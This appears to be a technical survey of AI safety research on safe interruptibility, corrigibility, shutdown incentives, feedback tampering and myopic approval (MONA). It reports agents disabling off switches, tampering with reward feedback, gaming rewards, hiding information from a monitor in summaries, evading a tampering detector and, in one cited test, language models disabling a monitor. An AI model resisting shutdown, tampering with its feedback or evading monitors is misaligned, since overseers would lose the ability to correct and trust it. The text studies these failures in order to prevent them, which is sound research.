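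*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result for Q-learning to any case where the action taken differs from the one the policy selected. The equation that Q-learning solves does not include such changes, so its solution is the best policy for an environment without them. By contrast, methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can favour policies that defeat supervision. These policies may steer towards less supervised states, for instance by disabling the switch, or get past a check, for instance by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects the network.

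### What the proof requires

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes that:

- the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- rewards are bounded;
- the learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity, but their squares do not;
- the agent's random exploration fades over time, yet it still tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.

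The conclusion applies only in the limit, so it does not bound how often the agent disables its switch during learning. If disabling the switch is one of the available actions, the last assumption requires the agent to try it infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The first assumption also excludes a switch that the agent can permanently destroy, because no action would then lead back to the states where the switch works.

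The probability that the agent obeys an interruption must also rise slowly. If the operator always interrupted the agent in some state and the agent always obeyed, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there. One schedule in the proof sets this probability to $\theta_t(s) = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$, where $n_t(s)$ counts visits to the state and $c'$ is at most 1. With $c' = 1$, the agent has a 10% chance of ignoring an interruption on its hundredth visit and a 1% chance on its ten-thousandth. Exploration can still be extremely slow. With four actions and an operator who calls for an interruption at every visit, the proof guarantees each action only about 3.6 tries on average in the first million visits. A smaller $c'$ makes the agent more obedient but slows exploration further.

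An agent that ignores interruptions when learning does not protect its off switch, even in the limit. If the shortest route to its goal runs over a button that disables the switch, the best policy for the uninterrupted task is to take that route and press the button.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, including environments with irreversible mistakes. But the definition compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still satisfy it.

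The proof also does not cover what happens when the operator hands control back to an agent that relies on memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated drone that sees other aircraft only intermittently and has to remember them. During an interruption, its memory keeps updating while someone else chooses the manoeuvres. The memory then held less usable information about the task, and the drone collided more often after regaining control. The best of three designs that feed information about interruptions into the memory cut these collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse.

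*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a broader standard for AI agents. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. Safe interruptibility removes one reason to tamper, but the mechanisms still need protection.

### Adding a shield

Safe exploration conflicts with the assumption that the agent tries every action. For example, a robot that must never enter the water cannot keep trying the step that would take it there.

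A fixed shield whose state the learner can observe leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and the argument for Q-learning works there if four conditions hold:

- The agent can still get from any state to any other by allowed actions.
- It tries every allowed action infinitely often.
- The maximum in its update covers only allowed actions. Otherwise, a blocked action whose starting estimate is too high would distort the other estimates forever, because the agent never tries it and so never corrects it.
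- The operator's interruptions also use allowed actions. "Stop moving" may not be one of them halfway down a staircase.

The agent then converges to the best policy that the shield allows, and the interruptions do not affect which policy that is.

Less of the guarantee holds if the shield breaks the connections between states. For example, if the shield lets the robot go down to the cellar but never back up, the robot stops learning about the rooms upstairs once it is in the cellar. The argument still applies within the cellar, so the robot learns the best policy for staying there, even if all the valuable work is upstairs.

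A shield can also extend the proof to some MDPs that are not connected. If the robot can destroy its off switch, the MDP is not connected, but blocking every action that destroys the switch can make it connected. The shield then keeps the switch intact during learning, and Q-learning keeps interruptions from biasing the final policy. The designer still needs a model that includes every way of destroying the switch.

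### Early tests on small grids

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural-network learners on eight safety problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. The learners were Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. In half of the problems, the reward left out something the designers cared about, and a score hidden from the learners measured it.

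| Problem | The temptation or danger | Result after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A button disables interruptions | A2C pressed it, Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | The short route pushes a box where nobody can retrieve it | Both took the short route |
| Absent supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when nobody watches | Both used it when unwatched |
| Reward gaming | Moving back and forth earns as much as finishing a boat race; a bucket over the head makes dry tomatoes look watered | Both exploited the flaws |
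| Self-modification | Whisky earns a small reward but makes later actions mostly random | Rainbow drank it, a Sarsa version of Rainbow did not |
| Changed environment | The lava is in a different place after training | Both did badly |
| Adversaries | An opponent hides the reward where the agent is least likely to look | A2C did nearly as well as possible, Rainbow did poorly |
| Safe exploration | Water destroys the robot | Both learned the route but entered the water more than 100 times |

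In the first problem, the agent had to pass through a cell where it had a 50% chance of getting stuck for the rest of the episode. It could remove this risk by making a detour to the button. Rainbow ignored the button, as the theory predicts for Q-learning. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the action that the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had chosen.

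The whisky test shows a drawback of the same property. The agent receives a reward of 5 for drinking the whisky and 50 for reaching the gold at the end, but after drinking it acts at random most of the time. Q-learning values each state as if the agent could follow its best policy from there, so it does not account for the agent's drunkenness, just as it does not account for the operator's interruptions. Langlois and Everitt confirm in theory that such learners do not avoid damaging themselves.

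Safe-Sarsa might avoid the whisky without learning to avoid interruption. Its value estimates leave out the operator's forced actions but include the randomness of its own policy, so they should reflect the whisky's effect. Leike and colleagues did not test Safe-Sarsa, and Orseau and Armstrong's proof would not cover this case because it requires the agent's randomness to fade.

Two years later, *Parenting* (2019) tested a learner guided by human preferences on a similar grid. The agent put 50 questions to a human "parent", who would never prefer a clip of it evading interruption. Afterwards, the agent did not press the button in any of 100 trials. This method relies on the parent recognising evasion, whereas Q-learning does not.

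### Several learners at once

A group of agents can fail to be safely interruptible even if each agent is safely interruptible on its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, so making it ignore its own interruptions would not help.

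The original definition also compares an agent with the best policy for its environment, but when several agents are learning, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace this definition with a condition on each update. Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate must not depend on how often anyone interrupts the agents. The agents must also keep trying every action in every state.

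Q-learners meet this condition if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they observe only their own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 but explores at random 10% of the time, so the first agent's choice of 0 succeeds 5% of the time. If an operator now forces the second agent to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, the choice of 0 succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The first agent learns from this drop without being able to tell that an interruption caused it.

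The fix is to tell every agent when any agent is interrupted, and to discard those steps. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model this introduces no bias, because whether an interruption happens does not depend on the outcome of the step. If agents were interrupted only when they arrived at a particular place, discarding those steps would make that place seem unreachable. The fix also wastes data: with ten agents and a 10% chance of interrupting each one, only 35% of steps remain. Even then, the condition does not guarantee that the agents converge to good policies, and interruptions can still influence which of several stable outcomes they reach.

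### Protecting the feedback with decoupled approval

Safe-Sarsa changes which action the learning update uses. A similar change can protect against an agent that tampers with its own feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises its score.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaces rewards with a supervisor's approval of individual actions, which already accounts for long-term consequences. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks the supervisor about the other, then updates its policy using only the supervisor's answer.

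Suppose a robot tidies or presses the button with equal probability. The supervisor's approval is 1 for tidying and 0 for pressing, but pressing adds 10 to the score the robot receives.

| Action | Score if the robot asks about the action it takes | Average score if it asks about an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | $1 + 5 = 6$ |
| Press the button | 10 | $0 + 5 = 5$ |

In the second case, the button raises both averages equally, so tidying keeps its lead of 1. In general, let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval, and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. The expected update to the policy is

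$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is always zero, so the tampering term is also zero. This result holds at every step of training, whereas safe interruptibility holds only in the limit. However, the result holds only on average, so a single update can still favour tampering.

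The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. This assumption fails if an action raises only its own score or overwrites every answer with a constant. The proof also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. Uesato and colleagues consider the tampering assumption too strong for many real settings, and it does not strictly hold in their own experiments.

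Those experiments used a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and its feedback passes through movable blocks. Pushing the blocks changes the score. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true reward.

| Learner | Tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
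| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback that the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last learner had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental, and the best decoupled learner matched it. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in a way the detector did not recognise. Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring future rewards, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. However, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval for about 100 million steps. People could not answer that many questions, and they may find it harder to judge actions that the agent does not take.

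Decoupled approval combines well with the other properties. The agent can ask about a dangerous action without performing it, so a shield can block the action while the agent still learns that the supervisor disapproves. The calculation above still holds with a shield or an interruption, as long as neither depends on which action the agent asks about. Since the update contains no future rewards, later interruptions cannot lower an action's score unless the supervisor takes them into account.

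### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the same short-sighted learning against plans that exploit the reward over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of an episode also strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead chooses each action to maximise

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

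where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later states or rewards. It therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, the kind of tampering that decoupled approval addresses.

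They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests, which its faulty programs passed. MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.
- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. The ordinary learner hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor did not notice. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality.
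- In a grid called Camera Dropbox, a camera ended the episode when it saw a box enter a hole. The ordinary learner blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in for a double reward. MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

The protection depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and using its result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy responded to them. MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as a program that prints the answers its tests expect. It also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot understand, so Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

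Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with trained classifiers. In the published data from the original experiment, the ordinary learner exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the best trained overseer, the agent never exploited the camera either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training to learn to exploit the camera.

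## Five shutdown-related properties in one ranked objective

An agent that has not learned to avoid interruption can still lie to its operators, or build a second agent that has no off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what else operators would need. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They looked for a utility function, a score that the agent maximises, that meets five requirements:

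1. The agent shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

It is hard to remove a robot's incentive to guard its shutdown button without creating an incentive to press it. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the robot. The robot gains by guarding the button if shutdown is worth 6, and by getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving, if shutdown is worth 14.

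Soares and colleagues tried adding a correction that always makes the two outcomes equally valuable. The agent then won't sacrifice any value to influence the button, but it also won't sacrifice any to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down. It can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad. For example, suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that builds an arm to press the button on tails values the toss at 10 instead of 5, because it counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed.

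### The argument against a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. The agent sees only part of the environment's state, and the environment contains:

- an action OFF, which shuts the agent down for good and earns 0 from then on;
- an action REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$, more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
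- catastrophic states that earn a positive reward although people consider them terrible.

The agent avoids OFF whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It chooses REWIRE because $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ is more than it could earn any other way. If the only route to a valuable resource passes through a catastrophe, it takes that route.

These conclusions depend heavily on three assumptions. The first is that the reward function assigns the wrong values to catastrophes, so the argument does not apply to one that assigns the right values. The second is that the agent treats $\bar r$ as real reward. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function would gain nothing from rewiring. The third is that the agent receives $\bar r$ from the moment it rewires, so the designer cannot penalize that step. If the step kept its own reward, a large enough penalty could deter rewiring. With $\gamma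 = 0.9$ and $\bar r = 3$, the later rewards are worth 27, so a penalty above 27 would deter an agent whose ordinary rewards are positive.

Nayebi's remedy is also a single number, a weighted sum of five objectives. In the 2026 version, Nayebi writes that it avoids the impossibility result because the weights let the safety objectives dominate the task. But the game used in the proof has no REWIRE action. If it had one, $\bar r$ would replace the weighted sum too. The impossibility result is therefore a reason to include safety objectives in the reward, but it does not show that they must be separate.

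### Five objectives in order

The remedy uses a version of the off-switch game, a simple model of an agent that a person can turn off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that in the original game, the agent lets the person turn it off only if it is uncertain about its own utility and treats the person's choice as evidence. Nayebi's version does not need this uncertainty.

Suppose a household robot wants to vacuum. It can ask its owner and wait for an answer, disable the switch and start without asking, or shut itself off. It can also send a message, such as "there are crumbs in the kitchen". The robot's utility is $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ fall from the first objective to the fifth:

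| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| $U_1$: deference | +1 for asking and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
| $U_2$: access to the switch | 0 if the probability that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 if it changes |
| $U_3$: truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
| $U_4$: low impact | 0 for no side effects, down to −1 |
| $U_5$: task | Between $-B$ and $B$ |

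The fourth objective adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. It penalises actions that affect a broad set of goals other than the task. The designer chooses $k$ auxiliary scores $u^{(i)}$ between 0 and 1, and the impact is the average change in their expected values:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u^{(i)}]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u^{(i)}]\,\Big|.$$

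Here $b'$ is the robot's belief about the world after its move, and $b_\varnothing$ is the belief used for comparison. Suppose the four auxiliary scores measure whether the switch works, the hall is clear, the vase is intact and the door is locked. If the robot's move lowers the probability that the switch works from 0.95 to 0.15 and changes nothing else, the impact is $0.8/4 = 0.2$, so $U_4 = -0.2$.

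In the first version of the paper, $b_\varnothing$ is the robot's current belief, so a candle that burns down by itself can count as the robot's impact. Nayebi later redefined $b_\varnothing$ as what would happen if the robot did nothing for one step, and added an auxiliary score for whether the robot's own objectives and weights stay the same.

### Checking the weights

For the safety objectives to dominate, the weights must satisfy three conditions:

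$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the low-impact score for the smallest impact that is not zero. Take the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, with $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, which means that an action has either no impact or the maximum. The conditions become $7 > 6.5$, $4 > 2.5$ and $3 > 2$, and all three hold.

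The proof compares each kind of failure with the same behaviour without the failure. Even if everything else goes as badly as possible for the robot that behaves well, and as well as possible for the one that fails, the robot that behaves well scores higher:

| Failure | Lowest utility without it | Highest utility with it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval, or shutting itself off | $7-4-3-1=-1$ | $-7+4+1=-2$ | 1 |
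| Lying while waiting | $7+4-3-1=7$ | $7-4+1=4$ | 3 |
| Having an impact while waiting and truthful | $7+4-1=10$ | $7+4-3+1=9$ | 1 |

A policy that maximises this utility therefore never fails. If a policy acts without approval with probability $P$, it loses at least $P \times 1$ compared with the best policy, so a policy close to the best can rarely do so. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be the policy's shortfall from the best possible utility and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ the largest error in the learned utility. Adding up the three kinds of failure gives

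$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Big(\frac11+\frac13+\frac11\Big)\varepsilon \approx 2.33\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

To keep the probability of failure below 1%, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.0043, which is about 0.013% of the utility's range of −20 to 12. Even with perfect planning, the learned utility would have to be within about 0.001 of the true one in every situation. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error, but the paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error. A neural network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in rare situations, such as when the owner reaches for the switch.

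Smaller impacts require larger weights. If $c_{\min} = -0.01$, the weights could be 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1. An error of 0.01 in the deference score would then change the utility by about 3, more than the whole range of the task score. Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to larger steps or ignoring impacts below a threshold. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead proposes a strict ranking, in which no amount of task reward can outweigh a shutdown instruction.

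The proof also assumes that some truthful message always leads to zero impact. Suppose vacuuming has a side effect that changes the auxiliary scores, even when the owner has approved the vacuuming. Avoiding the side effect then outweighs any gain from the task, so the robot prefers a truthful message that makes the owner say no. The designer therefore has to choose auxiliary scores that ordinary chores do not affect.

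The same method can include a sixth objective. Suppose the designer adds "do not reveal the door code", scored +1 or −1 and ranked between truthfulness and low impact. The weights 13, 7, 6.5, 3.5, 3 and 1 then work, with 3.5 on the new objective. The margins are 1 for deference, 1 for truthfulness, 2 for the door code and 1 for low impact, so the failure bound rises from $2.33\varepsilon$ to $3.5\varepsilon$. The weight on deference almost doubles, as does the effect of any error in measuring it. Each further objective of this kind roughly doubles the weights above it.

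### Several rounds

Nayebi extends the result to $T$ rounds in which the robot can also start new agents. These agents meet the fourth requirement by definition, because starting one copies the robot's objectives into it. The proof does not cover agents that the robot builds in some other way.

With several rounds, a failure now could pay off later. The proof therefore requires every margin to be larger than

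$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

For the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the sum is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below 1/41. The robot would then give almost no weight to rewards beyond the current round. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any $\gamma$ below 1/3 when $c_{\min} = -1$. But the margin for low impact is always less than $\alpha_4$, while the sum includes $\alpha_4$ and three larger weights. Solving the conditions together shows that no weights work when $\gamma$ is 1/11 or higher. For larger values, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but does not show that clipping preserves the margins.

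If there are no errors and the margins are large enough, the probability of failure is zero for any number of rounds. If there are errors, the bound on this probability grows rapidly with the number of rounds. For the same weights and $\gamma = 0.02$, it is about $11\varepsilon$ for one round, $29{,}000\,\varepsilon$ for three and $2\times10^{16}\,\varepsilon$ for ten. Later rounds hardly affect the discounted total, so a policy can be very close to the best and still fail in them.

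The theorem's other two parts are weak. One measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much control people have lost. After ten rounds without a failure, it guarantees only that the probability of this measure ever having passed one half is at most 98.8%. The other part guarantees that the agent benefits people if its expected task score in every round is at least $B$. Since $B$ is also the highest possible score, this covers only an agent that performs perfectly in every round, and the permitted error is then zero.

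### Agents that someone has modified

An attacker might replace the robot's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can answer it in every case. For any program, one can build a robot that stands still while running the program and blocks its own off switch if the program stops. A program that could always predict whether such a robot would misbehave could solve the halting problem.

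The same argument applies to many other properties, such as never breaking a plate. It does not rule out proofs about particular agents, or about every agent behind a correct shield.

Checking a limited number of steps is easier. Nayebi's test simulates the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the size of the agent's description. However, Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps, so a robot that blocks its switch in one run out of ten is unsafe but would almost always pass. A lower threshold would catch more of these robots, but, as with robust shields, sampling alone cannot show that the rate is zero.

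### Before the agent has learned its objectives

The failure bound is informative only for a policy that is already close to the best one. For the weights above, the bound is more than 100% when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.43. A robot that acts without asking half the time has a shortfall of at least 0.5, so the bound gives no information about it. An untrained robot that picks at random among its three moves fails at least two-thirds of the time. If the robot has to learn the deference score by trial and error, it must also try acting without approval.

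Nayebi provides no learning algorithm, limit on the number of samples or experiment. The designer could write the objectives into the robot in advance, as Nayebi suggests, but the robot would still have to learn a policy that maximises them. Nayebi says the natural next step is to develop methods for learning the objectives.

A shield could protect some of the properties in the meantime. "Never act without approval" is a never-property, so a shield that allows only asking and waiting would guarantee deference from the first step. A shield could also protect the switch, as with Q-learning. Truthfulness is harder, because the shield would have to check each statement against facts it may not be able to observe. Low impact requires estimating what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

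### Objections and rival proposals

Soares and colleagues had already objected that penalties for deception give an agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception does not cover. Nayebi replies that the low-impact objective blocks true statements that steer people towards irreversible outcomes. This still leaves room for misleading people about reversible ones. In the last step of Nayebi's proof, the robot picks the permitted true message with the best expected task score, given how the owner is likely to respond, so it could mention the crumbs and leave out the sleeping baby.

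Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a related property, shutdown instructability, through the agent's behaviour and its effect on the user. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. It must meet three conditions:

- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the user asks, instead of opening a new chat window.
- Vigilance: it makes sure that the user asks whenever shutting down would be better for her, given what she knows.
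- Caution: the expected result of shutting down is never worse for the user than a neutral outcome, so the chatbot cannot make itself indispensable.

An agent that meets all three provably does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the user asks the agent to shut down, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, and shutting down is at least neutral.

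Vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the user. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this could simply train the agent to pursue it. Nayebi makes the same objection but still assumes vigilance and caution to prove that the single-round agent benefits people. Nayebi's example of an owner who approves everything shows why the proof needs both assumptions. If each approved action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm in every round.

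Elliott Thornley instead proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He is responding to his own 2024 theorem, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six conditions on an agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers the expected result of staying on will reliably prevent shutdown, and one that prefers the result of being off will cause it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of the kind Thornley proposes in grid worlds, using a reward that encourages them to vary how long they run. The agents learned to collect coins almost as well as possible for each run length and did not favour longer runs.

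Thorstad criticises both steps. An agent that cares about what people want may no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button once someone has asked it to shut down, so one of the theorem's conditions may fail. The proposed agents can also waste opportunities. If a button extends a two-step run to five steps, they choose each length half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss.

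*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) deliberately gives up the third requirement by making shutdown the agent's goal. Ideally, an agent that became dangerously capable would escape an inner enclosure and switch itself off. The paper's proof sketch assumes that capabilities do not jump suddenly and that the agent really pursues shutdown.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives an earlier proof, for a design that adds a safety layer to agents that maximise a utility function. In an online post, *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, Holtman explains that the design meets the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and one more, under stated conditions, including that the environment contains no forces strong enough to break the safety layer.

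*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the reward so that the agent has no reason to resist corrections. The agent can refuse any correction without penalty. Its reward for an action is the return it predicts from taking that action and refusing correction, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it actually accepts. Suppose that, if the robot refuses shutdown, going straight to the goal is worth 10 and taking a detour to disable the switch is worth 8. Going straight and accepting shutdown then earns $10+\delta$, while the detour earns at most $8+\delta$.

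The agent maximises only its immediate reward (a discount factor of zero), a case that Nayebi's impossibility argument excludes. Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts corrections and loses no performance when nobody requests any. In a grid world, agents trained this way usually disabled an unauthorised shutdown signal and accepted the authorised one. Agents with ordinary rewards, with extra rewards for accepting corrections, or with a fixed rule to accept them almost never did both. In a test with three language models, describing the transformed goal in the prompt cut the rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

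Hudson's method also gives some protection early in training. For any given action, accepting a correction earns $\delta$ more than refusing it, however inaccurate the agent's predictions are. Training therefore favours acceptance from the start. An untrained policy may still refuse, though, and bad predictions can make the detour look worthwhile. To stop the agent from building other agents that resist correction, the designer also needs a list of the actions that would create them.

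## Learners that hand control to a trusted mentor

Most of the methods so far rely on knowledge the designer wrote down in advance, such as a list of forbidden events, a model of the environment or a set of ranked objectives. An agent without such knowledge has to find out what is dangerous in some other way, and trial and error leads to bad outcomes even for an ideal learner.

### Why trying everything ends in disaster

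Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that live through one unbroken run, without resets, in an environment that may depend on everything that has happened so far. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the following holds with probability one:

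$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy from then on, and $V^*$ is the best possible value. Both values count only reward from the agent's current situation onward, so a robot that has already fallen down the stairs and broken can still meet this modest standard.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an agent meeting even this standard, any given event either happens or the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a robot that can no longer reach a staircase, a road or a power socket can do little else.

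The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the robot puts its arm in the oven three times and then never again. A second world could be identical except that a fourth attempt brings maximum reward forever. The robot never makes the fourth attempt, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world it misses this reward at every opportunity, and its value never approaches the best possible. A computer could simulate the second world, so an agent that becomes optimal in every such world has to make the fourth attempt, and then the fifth. The same argument applies to any finite plan that a program can describe, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

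The theorem assumes no place in the real environment offers near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything even without this assumption. Requiring the gap to shrink only on average helps little, because the agent then escapes only the dangers it rarely has a chance to try.

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible assumed that the agent keeps trying every action. In environments this general, aiming for the best possible reward leads an agent to experiment constantly.

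An agent can escape by giving up that aim. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that B will never switch to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always choosing A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that B will never switch. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent chooses A forever, which may mean missing a large reward or avoiding a disaster.

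Cohen and colleagues propose making exploration safer by having a mentor choose the exploratory actions. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same situation.

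The experiment placed Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with traps that deduct 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the theorem covers only Mentee's reward, and Mentee's own plans can still lead it into a trap if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

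### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee decides when to ask the mentor for help by updating its beliefs about every environment a computer could simulate, which no real machine can do. A more practical rule is to ask whenever the current situation is unlike any in which the mentor has already helped.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first applied this rule to safety alone. In its model, $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids a catastrophe at step $t$. The agent never observes this probability. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor must tend to zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. The requirement limits total risk rather than average risk because small risks add up over a long run.

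Access to a mentor does not solve the problem by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. They also assume "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one:

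$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

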